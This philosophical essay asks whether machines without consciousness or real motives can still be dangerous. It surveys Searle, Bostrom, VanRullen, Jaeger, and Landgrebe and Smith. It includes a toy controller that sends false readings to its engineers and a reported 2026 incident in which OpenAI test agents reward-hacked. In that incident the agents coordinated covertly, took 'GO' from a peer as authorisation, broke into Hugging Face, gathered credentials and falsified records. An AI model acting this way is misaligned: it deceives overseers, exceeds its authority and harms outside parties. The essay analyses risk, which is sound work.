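In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh the evidence without choosing a theory of consciousness. They combined 13 perspectives, weighting each by how plausible a small group of experts found it, and used 206 indicators, such as whether a system contains carbon-based molecules and whether it represents itself. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, in favour of it in chickens, and very strongly in favour of it in humans. But the evidence against the language models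 was not decisive, and it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a far simpler chatbot. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking their model's probabilities at face value.

The claim that no machine can be conscious is therefore serious, but nobody has established it. Even if it is true, that does not mean machines are safe.

### What unconscious machines could still do

Seth writes that his positive arguments apply to consciousness specifically and not to "neurocognitive function in general". He accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself count as intelligent, whereas a simulation of consciousness would be conscious only if computation were sufficient for consciousness.

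Seth does allow that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that no computer can simulate well enough. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living material gives access to abilities that other materials do not. Seth calls this idea provocative and does not claim to have shown it. To remove the risk, it would also have to be true of the abilities that make a system dangerous.

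In his discussion of AI ethics, Seth assumes that unconscious systems can cause trouble. He thinks a conscious machine might have interests of its own, which would further complicate the problem of making AI act in line with human values. This implies that the problem already exists for unconscious machines. He also expects machines that only seem conscious to exploit people, who may follow a chatbot's bad advice or give up their privacy because they feel that it cares about them. Seth thinks the impression that a machine is conscious could persist even in people who know better, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. His reviewer doubts that a machine has to seem conscious to exploit people in this way, since it could also win their trust by seeming wise or knowledgeable.

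Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, separates two views in a way that helps to show which versions of biological naturalism bear on whether a machine could be dangerous. On the first, which he tentatively attributes to Godfrey-Smith, consciousness requires some kind of outward behaviour or broad mental organisation that computers cannot achieve. On the second, which he tentatively attributes to Searle, a computer might match a conscious animal in all those respects and still feel nothing, because consciousness also depends on fine-grained processes that the computer lacks.

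If the view Schwitzgebel attributes to Searle is right, a machine's lack of consciousness gives no reassurance, because the machine would behave just as a conscious one would. The view he attributes to Godfrey-Smith might give some, since it implies that computers cannot do certain things, but it is harder to defend. If frogs are conscious, for instance, its supporters have to say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and broad mental organisation. Schwitzgebel agrees that computers cannot yet match a frog in these ways and are not especially good at acting in real time in a complicated world. But he sees no strong reason to think they never will be able to, given how well fast digital machines approximate continuous and parallel processes.

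Some writers try to avoid the issue by denying that machines are either conscious or intelligent. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, attributes this position to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Hoel agrees that language models are not conscious, but he thinks it implausible that systems able to talk at length about almost any subject understand nothing. He argues that people can accept what the machines can do without believing that they feel anything.

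### Two axes

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen examines the link between consciousness and danger more directly. He considers systems with both the ability and the objective, direct or indirect, to wipe out humanity. He leaves out deliberate misuse by people, because the danger then comes mostly from the users.

VanRullen places intelligence on one axis and consciousness on another. By intelligence he means, as Seth does, the ability to achieve goals. To a first approximation, he claims, the existential risk rises with intelligence and does not depend on consciousness at all. If *I* stands for intelligence and *C* for consciousness, the risk is

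*R*(*I*, *C*) ≈ *f*(*I*),

where *f* is an increasing function. A highly intelligent system with no experience, which philosophers call a zombie, would on this account be as dangerous as an equally intelligent system with a rich inner life. The graph illustrates his claim and does not come from measurements.

To support it, VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without making it more intelligent. The result would be a conscious system about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, and it is hard to see how that could lead to human extinction. He admits that the comparison with animals is loose and that his low opinion of current AI, which he bases on how poorly the systems generalise beyond their training, is controversial. But the thought experiment works just as well with a more capable system, as long as the wand doesn't change what the system can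 do or what it pursues.

VanRullen's wand shows that adding consciousness need not add danger. The argument about superintelligence depends more on whether a lack of consciousness removes danger, and a thought experiment by Stuart Russell, which VanRullen quotes, comes closer to addressing that. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Someone then tells you that the program will also create a form of machine consciousness. Russell says this should not change your prediction at all. Being told that the program will not be conscious should not change it either, because you based the prediction on the code, which is still the same.

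Russell's example shows that being unconscious would not make a machine harmless if it had every ability that the danger requires. But the example assumes a program with those abilities, and a critic can deny that any unconscious program could have them. Searle's claim that such a machine has no real motives is a separate objection, about goals.

VanRullen assumes throughout that conscious machines are possible. If they are not, he writes, his paper is "futile but inoffensive", because something that cannot exist poses no existential risk. This reasoning applies only to conscious AI. If existential risk depends only on a machine's intelligence, the risk is the same even if no machine can be conscious.

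If machines cannot be conscious, some dangers would still be removed. VanRullen describes one, which he names after *I, Robot*, in which people treat a conscious AI as a mindless tool and it turns on them because it has been suffering. That cannot happen if machines cannot suffer. The absence of consciousness would also remove a possible safeguard, since some researchers hope that conscious machines would feel empathy for people. But Bostrom and Russell worry about a system that resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its objective, and such a system does not need to feel mistreated.

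### Abilities that might need consciousness

The best objection to VanRullen's picture is that its axes, intelligence and consciousness, may not be independent. Consciousness might have evolved because it is useful, and a machine without it might never become very capable. In animals, greater intelligence and richer experience may well go together. Seth thinks the two are probably independent in principle, but accepts that some forms of intelligence might require consciousness in practice.

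VanRullen calls this possibility conscious supremacy. He takes the term from Ken Mogi, who modelled it on "quantum supremacy", the idea that quantum computers can do some things far more easily than ordinary ones. Mogi suggested that some tasks might be radically easier for conscious beings. He also advised against training unconscious AI on such tasks, because he thought it more likely to end up with the wrong goals. VanRullen uses the term for a stronger hypothesis, that unconscious systems cannot acquire some advanced abilities at all. He lists several abilities that researchers have linked to consciousness:

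- grounded or embodied cognition, which connects words and concepts to perception and action;
- metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, as when a person notices that they do not know the answer;
- the formation of concepts;
- slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2, and general reasoning ability.

Seth gives a similar list of things that current AI does badly and that seem to go with consciousness in people, including metacognition, quick generalisation to new situations and learning from small amounts of data.

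Deliberate reasoning is the easiest of these to check. Even if people need conscious thought to reason logically, as some psychologists have argued, that does not show that every reasoner needs it. Current language models do something comparable in chain-of-thought reasoning, when they work through intermediate steps before answering. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, describes AI's advances in mathematics over a few weeks as "staggering". Mathematics is a good test because the validity of a proof does not depend on whether its author was conscious.

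Nobody knows for certain whether these systems are conscious, and Fleming thinks a flat yes and a flat no are both dubious. The answer makes little difference here. If the systems are not conscious, then advanced mathematical reasoning does not require consciousness, and if they are, then machines can be conscious. Either way, any supposed inability to be conscious will not stop machines from reasoning well about mathematics.

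A defender could reply that mathematics is a special case. VanRullen thinks that AI systems do well on tests largely because their training has grown to cover more and more tasks, so the tests resemble something the systems have already seen. Consciousness might be what lets people cope with situations unlike any they have met before. If so, progress in AI should stall when it reaches such situations. But VanRullen also allows that training on almost every conceivable task might get around the problem, and says that this looks more achievable than it once did.

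The evidence on metacognition is less clear. Language models talk about their own states and sometimes appear to introspect, but VanRullen gives little weight to this because the models' training encourages them to talk that way whether or not they are monitoring anything. Seth counted effective metacognition among the weaknesses of AI in 2025. A sceptic can fairly say machines have not yet matched people at metacognition.

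Shiller and colleagues describe self-modelling as having a working model of one's own abilities and limits, which the system can use to predict its behaviour. This description does not mention experience, so poor self-modelling does not imply that consciousness is what is missing. A program that estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and asks for help when the estimate is low, already models itself to a small extent. Schwitzgebel includes higher-order self-monitoring among the things that ordinary computers could in principle achieve. Poor metacognition does not obviously make a powerful system safe, since a system that cannot tell when it is wrong may do damage by mistake.

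Suppose, however, that some ability the danger depends on really does require consciousness. Whether this removes the risk depends on whether machines can be conscious:

| | Machines can be conscious | Machines cannot be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous abilities require consciousness** | A conscious machine could be dangerous | No machine could be dangerous in this way |
| **Dangerous abilities do not require consciousness** | A machine could be dangerous with or without consciousness | An unconscious machine could be dangerous |

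Only the top right-hand case supports the sceptic. In the top left-hand case, conscious supremacy could increase the risk. VanRullen expects that if unconscious systems stopped improving, companies racing to build more capable AI would end up making conscious systems, on purpose or by accident, to get the missing abilities. Consciousness and existential risk would then rise together. He also imagines a good outcome, in which every system capable enough to be dangerous is conscious and every conscious system cares about people, but he calls it "probably wishful thinking".

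It is also hard to argue both that machines cannot be conscious and that this would limit what they can do, as the sceptic must. Separating consciousness sharply from computation and behaviour, as Searle did, makes the first claim easier to believe but the second harder to defend. Searle himself held that a machine without consciousness could behave exactly like a conscious being.

The view that Schwitzgebel associates with Godfrey-Smith avoids this difficulty because it denies computers both consciousness and some of the abilities that go with it. But then the reassurance comes from the missing abilities, and the lack of consciousness adds nothing to it. The reassurance also holds only if a machine would need those abilities to out-plan humanity. A computer that could never move around a pond as well as a frog might still be very good at planning.

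## Whether a machine without a mind can have goals

Searle argued that a computer wants nothing, however capable it is, and so will never turn on people of its own accord. On this view, a machine that could plan a war as well as a general might still have no reason to start one. Searle raised this objection in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Luciano Floridi, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014.

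### Searle's argument from motives

In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence that set out by itself to destroy humanity would need a malicious motive, and the motive would have to be real.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore no computer will set out by itself to destroy humanity.

The case for (3) is serious but unproven. Suppose it is true, because the dispute about danger is over (1) and (2).

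Searle supports (2) by distinguishing things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes him applying this to arithmetic. He says that he really is computing when he adds 2 and 2 in his head, whereas his pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that count as addition because people interpret them that way. Similarly, he thinks engineers can design a computer to behave as if it had motives, but nothing psychological is going on inside it.

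Searle even denies that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess. He argues that to play, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and of many other things, such as a knight threatening his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. He concludes that a superintelligent computer would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

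Searle concedes that for many purposes, such as flying an aeroplane or winning at chess, the right behaviour is enough and it does not matter whether the computer is conscious. He also finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human they recognise. So he thinks mindless machines are dangerous, but only in the way that other tools are.

Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, agrees with Searle. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he writes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs. He argues that if people rewrite a computer's instructions to keep themselves in charge, the computer will not object, because it does not want anything.

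Searle's argument doesn't rely on the claim that nobody can copy a human mind. He compares an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood without containing any muscle tissue. He says that nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential, and that an artificial brain made of different materials may be possible, provided it has the same causal powers as a real one. Such a brain would be conscious, so it could have real motives, including malicious ones. His reassurance therefore applies only to machines that do nothing more than run programs.

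### The replies

Searle had written that if the inner processes of an artificial brain are wrong, its behaviour is irrelevant. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in what it does. Searle's remark is reasonable advice for someone trying to build a mind, since a machine could act like a person without having a mind. But it is poor advice for judging danger, because a driverless car can hit a pedestrian whether or not it has a mind.

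Hibbard also lists dangers that involve no malice. One is wireheading, in which a system that learns from approval finds a way to get it without doing what people wanted. The system might feed itself false observations or change whoever gives the approval. For example, a companion program scored on how satisfied its users say they are could raise its score by making them easier to please. Hibbard expects people competing with one another to be careless about these dangers.

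Bostrom had addressed the objection in his book. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, he says he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality. Unlike Searle, he thinks it could, but he says the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle's review does not mention the footnote.

MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. Anyone in that position would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. It would not matter whether Deep Blue meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. MIRI similarly points out that people can predict what a bear will do without settling whether bears are conscious.

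The argument needs "motive" to mean the same thing in (1) and (2), but neither of the following meanings makes both premises convincing. If a motive is something a conscious mind feels, (2) is true by definition, but (1) is doubtful, since a machine might destroy people without feeling anything. If a motive is a goal in the behavioural sense, (1) is much more plausible, but (2) is false, because Deep Blue had such a goal and Searle himself says it was not conscious. Its moves tended to bring about won positions, even against the best player in the world.

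Searle could reply that a behavioural goal is also a matter of interpretation, like the calculator's addition. But he accepts that the electrical changes inside a computer are real whether or not anyone interprets them. If those changes open a valve, the water can drown someone downstream, however anyone interprets the computation. New Savanna makes a similar complaint, calling Searle's argument a "semantic quibble" that misses the question of whether such a machine can be built.

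Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar who accepts much of what Searle says about consciousness, criticises the comparison with the heart. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), he asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror. It cannot, so it duplicates a real heart in one respect and not in others, and he thinks this is true of everything artificial. If he is right, we should judge a machine by the respects that matter for the purpose at hand, which means pumping for a heart patient and effects on people for an assessment of danger.

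None of this shows that machines will have dangerous goals. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, an internet forum discussion started by Forumite (2022), one commenter objects that Searle generalises from a spell-checker on a laptop to every possible computer. The examples on Bostrom's side also have limits, and generalising from Deep Blue to a machine that could outwit humanity would be the opposite mistake.

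### Deep Blue, weeds and a trading program

Deep Blue is a good example of a goal without a mind, but its goal did not extend beyond the chessboard. The program searched only through chess moves, so it could not have planned to stop someone from unplugging the computer. MIRI describes the system that worries Bostrom as an analogue of Deep Blue that is expert at arranging the physical world instead of chess pieces. MIRI concedes that such a system would need more general ways of choosing what to do and an ability to learn the rules of unfamiliar environments. We cannot tell from Deep Blue's victory whether anyone can build one.

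MIRI's example of invasive species counts against the idea that destruction requires malice. But invasive species are alive, so someone who thinks that only living things have goals can accept the example without changing their view.

Knight Capital's defective trading software was neither alive nor conscious. MIRI says that Bostrom's argument relies on three assumptions relevant to this case: faulty code can have real consequences, a generalised Deep Blue can be written, and code that differs from what was intended would not necessarily disable the machine. The Knight Capital case is evidence for the first and, on a small scale, the third, since the software kept trading efficiently while doing something its programmers had not intended. It is not evidence for the second. The software also did nothing to prevent people from stopping it, so a sceptic can fairly call the episode an expensive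 accident with a tool.

### A hundred units of water

Russell's point about variables that an objective leaves out shows how an ordinary tool can come to do damage that nobody chose. Suppose that a controller divides 100 units of water a day between a factory and a river. The factory gets *f* and the river gets *r*, so

*f* + *r* = 100.

The controller's score depends only on the factory's output, 10√*f*. In Russell's terms, the objective depends on *k* = 1 of the *n* = 2 variables.

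| Water to the factory | Water to the river | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 80 |
| 81 | 19 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last 19 units add only 10 to the score, but the score has no penalty for taking them from the river, so the highest-scoring plan leaves the river dry. This outcome doesn't require any malice. Russell says that this will *often* happen, not that it always will. If the factory could use only 64 units, sending it more would not raise the score, and the river might keep some water by luck.

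The obvious remedy is to include the river in the score. With a score of 10√*f* + 5√*r*, the best division gives the factory 80 units and the river 20. Whether 20 is enough depends on whether 5 was the right weight, and the formula still omits the wells of a nearby village. Russell's larger worry is that human values are very difficult to define, so any formula is likely to leave something out.

A sceptic will say that the engineers would notice the dry river and change the controller, and with a simple controller they would. Suppose that they inspect the river after 10 days and hold the factory to 64 units for the next 90. The total score over the 100 days is then

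10 × 100 + 90 × 80 = 8,200.

If the river gauge had shown a normal flow and the engineers had not intervened, the total would have been 10,000. A controller that can only set *f* cannot exploit this difference. But if the system can also send the engineers the gauge readings and predict how they will respond, the plan with the highest score includes false readings.

This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it is also the answer to Levine. A system that selects plans by their score may select one that stops new instructions from arriving, even though Levine is right that a computer without desires would not object to them. A table is a bad comparison because it does not choose between plans.

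Searle considers machines that a person has programmed to kill and machines that decide for themselves to kill. The water controller is neither, since its designers wanted a productive factory and it never wished to hurt anything. It fits what Grey and Segerie (2025) call "misalignment" in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety. They separate this from "misuse", which is deliberate harm by people and covers the machines programmed to kill. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended, and their definition does not mention malice or consciousness.

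### Goals of one's own

Jaeger's objection, that only self-producing organisms have goals of their own, is harder to answer than Searle's because it does not depend on malice. An organism that stops maintaining itself dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, whatever anyone thinks. Sugar is good for a bacterium, for example. Winning at chess was good for IBM, but it is hard to see how it was good for Deep Blue. Jaeger's idea gives a principled reason for saying that a machine's goals are not its own, without relying on consciousness, which is difficult to detect.

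Jaeger developed the argument with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman in a 2022 paper on the limits of AGI. It concerns affordances, the opportunities that an agent's surroundings offer it. A stone, for instance, can be thrown or used to prop open a door. The three argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have, that an algorithm therefore cannot deal with them, and that only organisms can find and exploit new ones.

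Suppose they are right that no algorithm has goals of its own. To conclude that no algorithm is dangerous by itself, we also have to assume that borrowed goals cannot lead to serious harm. That is the linking premise again, and accepting it means confusing where a goal comes from with how a system pursues it. A heat-seeking missile gets its goal entirely from its designers, but it still turns when the aircraft it is following turns, so the pilot is no safer.

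The missile is flexible in only one way. The more obstacles a system can get around, the more flexibly it pursues its goal, and a system that could get around nearly all of them would be hard to stop wherever its goal came from. A virus has no metabolism and relies on a host cell to copy it, so by Jaeger's standard it presumably has no goals of its own either, yet viruses still kill people.

A borrowed goal can be one that nobody chose, so a defender can't take reassurance from its human origin. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding results, rather than setting their goals directly as people set a thermostat. A system can therefore learn to pursue something that earned the reward in training but that nobody intended, even though, as Jaeger says, everything it learned came from people's instructions and data.

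The claim about affordances is a better defence. If algorithms cannot find new uses for things, they will run out of ways around obstacles, and people will be able to contain them. But this argument, like the one about consciousness, relies on the algorithms lacking an ability, and it would be just as strong if their goals were not borrowed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could run commands on a computer and take many steps without a person directing each one. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. An agent shows that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

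Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent soon joined it.

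The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Early accounts had given a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

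Words such as "inferred" describe what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. A reader who agrees with Searle can put them all in quotation marks, but the agents' behaviour remains the same.

The inference was also wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found the flag, and that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". In the behavioural sense, their goal was to pass a check that did not exist.

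In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible to pass legitimately. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try things they weren't allowed to do.

Nobody involved has suggested malice. OpenAI said in July that the models had no malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI also reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack does not refute Searle's first premise if that premise is about the destruction of humanity, which was not at stake. It does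 show that software can attack a company without a person telling it to and without any malicious motive that anyone has found.

The incident also bears on borrowed goals. The original goal came from OpenAI, as Jaeger would expect, but some agents moved far from it. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group.

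Agents also took goals from one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. No person had given either agent the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

As for affordances, the agents turned a service for installing software packages into a message board, a new use that nobody at OpenAI had listed for them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that leaving notes in shared storage is an old human trick, which the models could have picked up from their training data. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. The episode therefore doesn't prove that algorithms can find uses that are new in the strong sense, but it does suggest that recombining old tricks is enough to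 get past defences that a capable company thought adequate.

The agents were far from a superintelligence. They got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues saw extensive attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but in the cases they examined, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read very long transcripts. They were not asked to determine whether the agents they studied would have done something worse in other circumstances.

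### Unintended objective or human error

The incident can be seen as agents pursuing an objective that nobody intended. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software, but the agents pursued a passing score. The company calls this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. It found that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website display a particular time, although the site gave it no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

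This case is like the water controller, except that the system had more options. Breaking into other people's computers did not lower its score, because the score did not measure their security.

The incident can also be understood as a series of human mistakes. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and its monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the improvised board, and those on call advised that they did not need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could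 have prompted an earlier response.

The best evidence for this second account comes from later experiments by OpenAI. Giving a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. But if the result holds, the behaviour depended heavily on a set-up that people had chosen and could have changed.

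A sceptic such as Marks, who compares AI to fire, could argue that this supports his view, because people misused a powerful tool, learned from the accident and improved their precautions. On 19 July, eleven days after the board had reappeared, OpenAI did detect the agents and began to shut them down.

However, the mistakes explain only why the agents had the opportunity. A missing safeguard gave 700 programs a way into another company's servers, but they used it because they kept looking for ways to pass a test. They searched the safeguards for weaknesses and told other agents what they found. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

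Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. This makes it harder to blame one careless team, although companies that all test their models with weakened safeguards could be making the same mistake.

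## Whether general intelligence requires a model of the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can build a superintelligence, so they do not need to ask what one would want. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Walid Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, calls it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI", though he doubts its conclusion.

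OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month the book came out. Smith (2024) wrote in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that nothing in the argument had changed since then, and Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept its core in their revised second edition.

### Complex systems and adequate models

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human brain and body.
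2. To build a machine with equal or greater intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how such a system behaves, in a form that a computer can run.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore nobody can build a machine with equal or greater intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith divide intelligence into two kinds. Primal intelligence, which they think all animals have, is the ability to adapt to new situations. Objectifying intelligence, which they think only humans have, includes reasoning, planning and abstract thought. By their definition, a parrot that masters an unfamiliar situation at its first attempt is intelligent, but AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not, because they think it cannot solve problems unlike those it has already met.

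Smith distinguishes complex systems from what he calls logic systems, which can be complicated but whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. His examples of complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange and the earth's climate. His logic systems include a phone, a car and the solar system. The Chernobyl power station was a logic system in normal operation and became a complex one when the power surge began on 26 April 1986.

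Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith use to identify complex systems:

- the system's parts and boundary change over time;
- it has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways and can change their roles;
- several of the basic physical forces act in it at once;
- it is non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its possible states does not reveal the path it will take;
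- an outside source of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium;
- its behaviour depends on surroundings that also keep changing;
- it is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Chaos is the easiest of these to put in numbers. Suppose that a forecaster's starting measurements contain an error *e*<sub>0</sub>, and that the error doubles every two days. After *t* days it is

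*e<sub>t</sub>* = *e*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup>.

The forecaster needs measurements 32 times as precise to predict 20 days ahead as accurately as she now predicts 10, and about 1,000 times as precise to predict 30. Better instruments and faster computers help, but each extra day requires more added precision than the last.

Landgrebe and Smith require a model to be "synoptic" and "adequate", but not perfect. A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build a system or reproduce its behaviour, and adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. For example, nobody has a general exact solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity, but Simon points out that NASA has collected samples from one asteroid and knocked another off course. Its approximations were adequate for those missions. Much of the dispute is about what a model would have to be good enough to do.

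Landgrebe and Smith support (3) with a short argument and a long one. The short argument is that any program running on a computer is a process in a logic system, and so can model only another logic system. Simon thinks this confuses a mock-up with a mathematical description. A program can describe a storm even though the computer is not a storm. He also mentions the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, yet people may have to run the program to find out what it will do.

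The long argument, which is better, is that each available kind of mathematics fails on some feature of complex systems. For modern AI, the main difficulty is data. A statistical model learns from past examples, and Smith argues that past examples of a complex system do not represent what it will do next. Saba gives the example of self-driving cars. Once enough of them were on the road, they would change the traffic they had learned from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation poses the same difficulty, since even the right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone.

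Simon agrees that these limits are real and grants (3) for the sake of argument. Most of the criticism is about how permanent the limits are and whether they prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine.

### Practical and logical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility. He separates two claims:

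- no mathematical method that people now know can model complex systems;
- no method that could ever exist can model them.

Most of the evidence in Landgrebe and Smith's book supports the weaker claim, but the "never" in its title is justified only if the stronger claim is true. Alan Turing gave a real proof of impossibility when he showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. He derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable contradiction in the book.

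They doubt that new mathematics will help, because it would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. "We are not holding our breath", they say in University at Buffalo's announcement of the book. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. Saba similarly replies that "never" is a very long time.

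Landgrebe and Smith reply that the barrier is human mathematical ability, because people can describe regularities mathematically but not irregularities. Even if this conjecture is true, people would be unable to build an intelligent machine only if they had to describe its behaviour first.

Saba doubts that they do. He recalls a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that people can build systems they do not understand. Saba's example is a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Perhaps nobody can predict mathematically what it will do, but an ordinary computer can still run it. Rapaport adds that people built steam engines without being able to analyse them fully. Both examples count against (2), even if no new mathematics is ever developed.

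### Coping without prediction

A defender of (2) can reply that intelligence is a special case, because an intelligent system has to deal with other complex systems. People deal successfully with changing markets, weather and other people. If a computer could do this only by predicting these systems, and it cannot predict them, then human intelligence must be more than computation.

Simon calls this the coping argument and thinks it uses "cope" in two ways. If coping means doing as well as someone who could accurately predict the weather or the stock market, people do not cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If it means only getting by as people do, it does not require accurate predictions, so there is no reason to demand them from a computer.

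A simple calculation shows how a machine can deal with something it cannot predict. Suppose that a ship is *x<sub>t</sub>* kilometres off course after *t* hours. Every hour the autopilot removes half the error, and the wind pushes the ship by an amount *w<sub>t</sub>*, which may be up to one kilometre in either direction. Then

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = ½*x<sub>t</sub>* + *w<sub>t</sub>*.

If the ship starts within 2 kilometres of its course, halving the error leaves at most 1 kilometre and the wind adds at most 1 more, so the ship always stays within 2 kilometres. The autopilot needs no forecast, however chaotic the wind is. In Landgrebe and Smith's own terms, a very crude model is adequate for this purpose. But the guarantee depends on the wind never pushing the ship more than 1 kilometre in an hour. A hurricane would exceed that limit, and people often have to deal with events for which nobody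 set limits in advance.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the coping argument, as Simon states it, has a flaw, but deny that they make that argument. They say their argument is about our inability to model any complex system, including the one that lets a parrot find food. Simon therefore also considers what it would take to model a brain.

Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* compares modelling the brain to modelling a hurricane. Forecasters may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate one that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, chaos in the brain might make a particular person's choices unpredictable and still allow someone to build a system that chooses intelligently. AGI would not require an exact prediction of even one person, since no two people make all the same choices and both can be intelligent.

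Simon's other comparison is with the drum machines of the 1980s. They could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people still made music with them. To show that a computer cannot be intelligent, Landgrebe and Smith must show that what it leaves out is essential to intelligence, not merely to being human.

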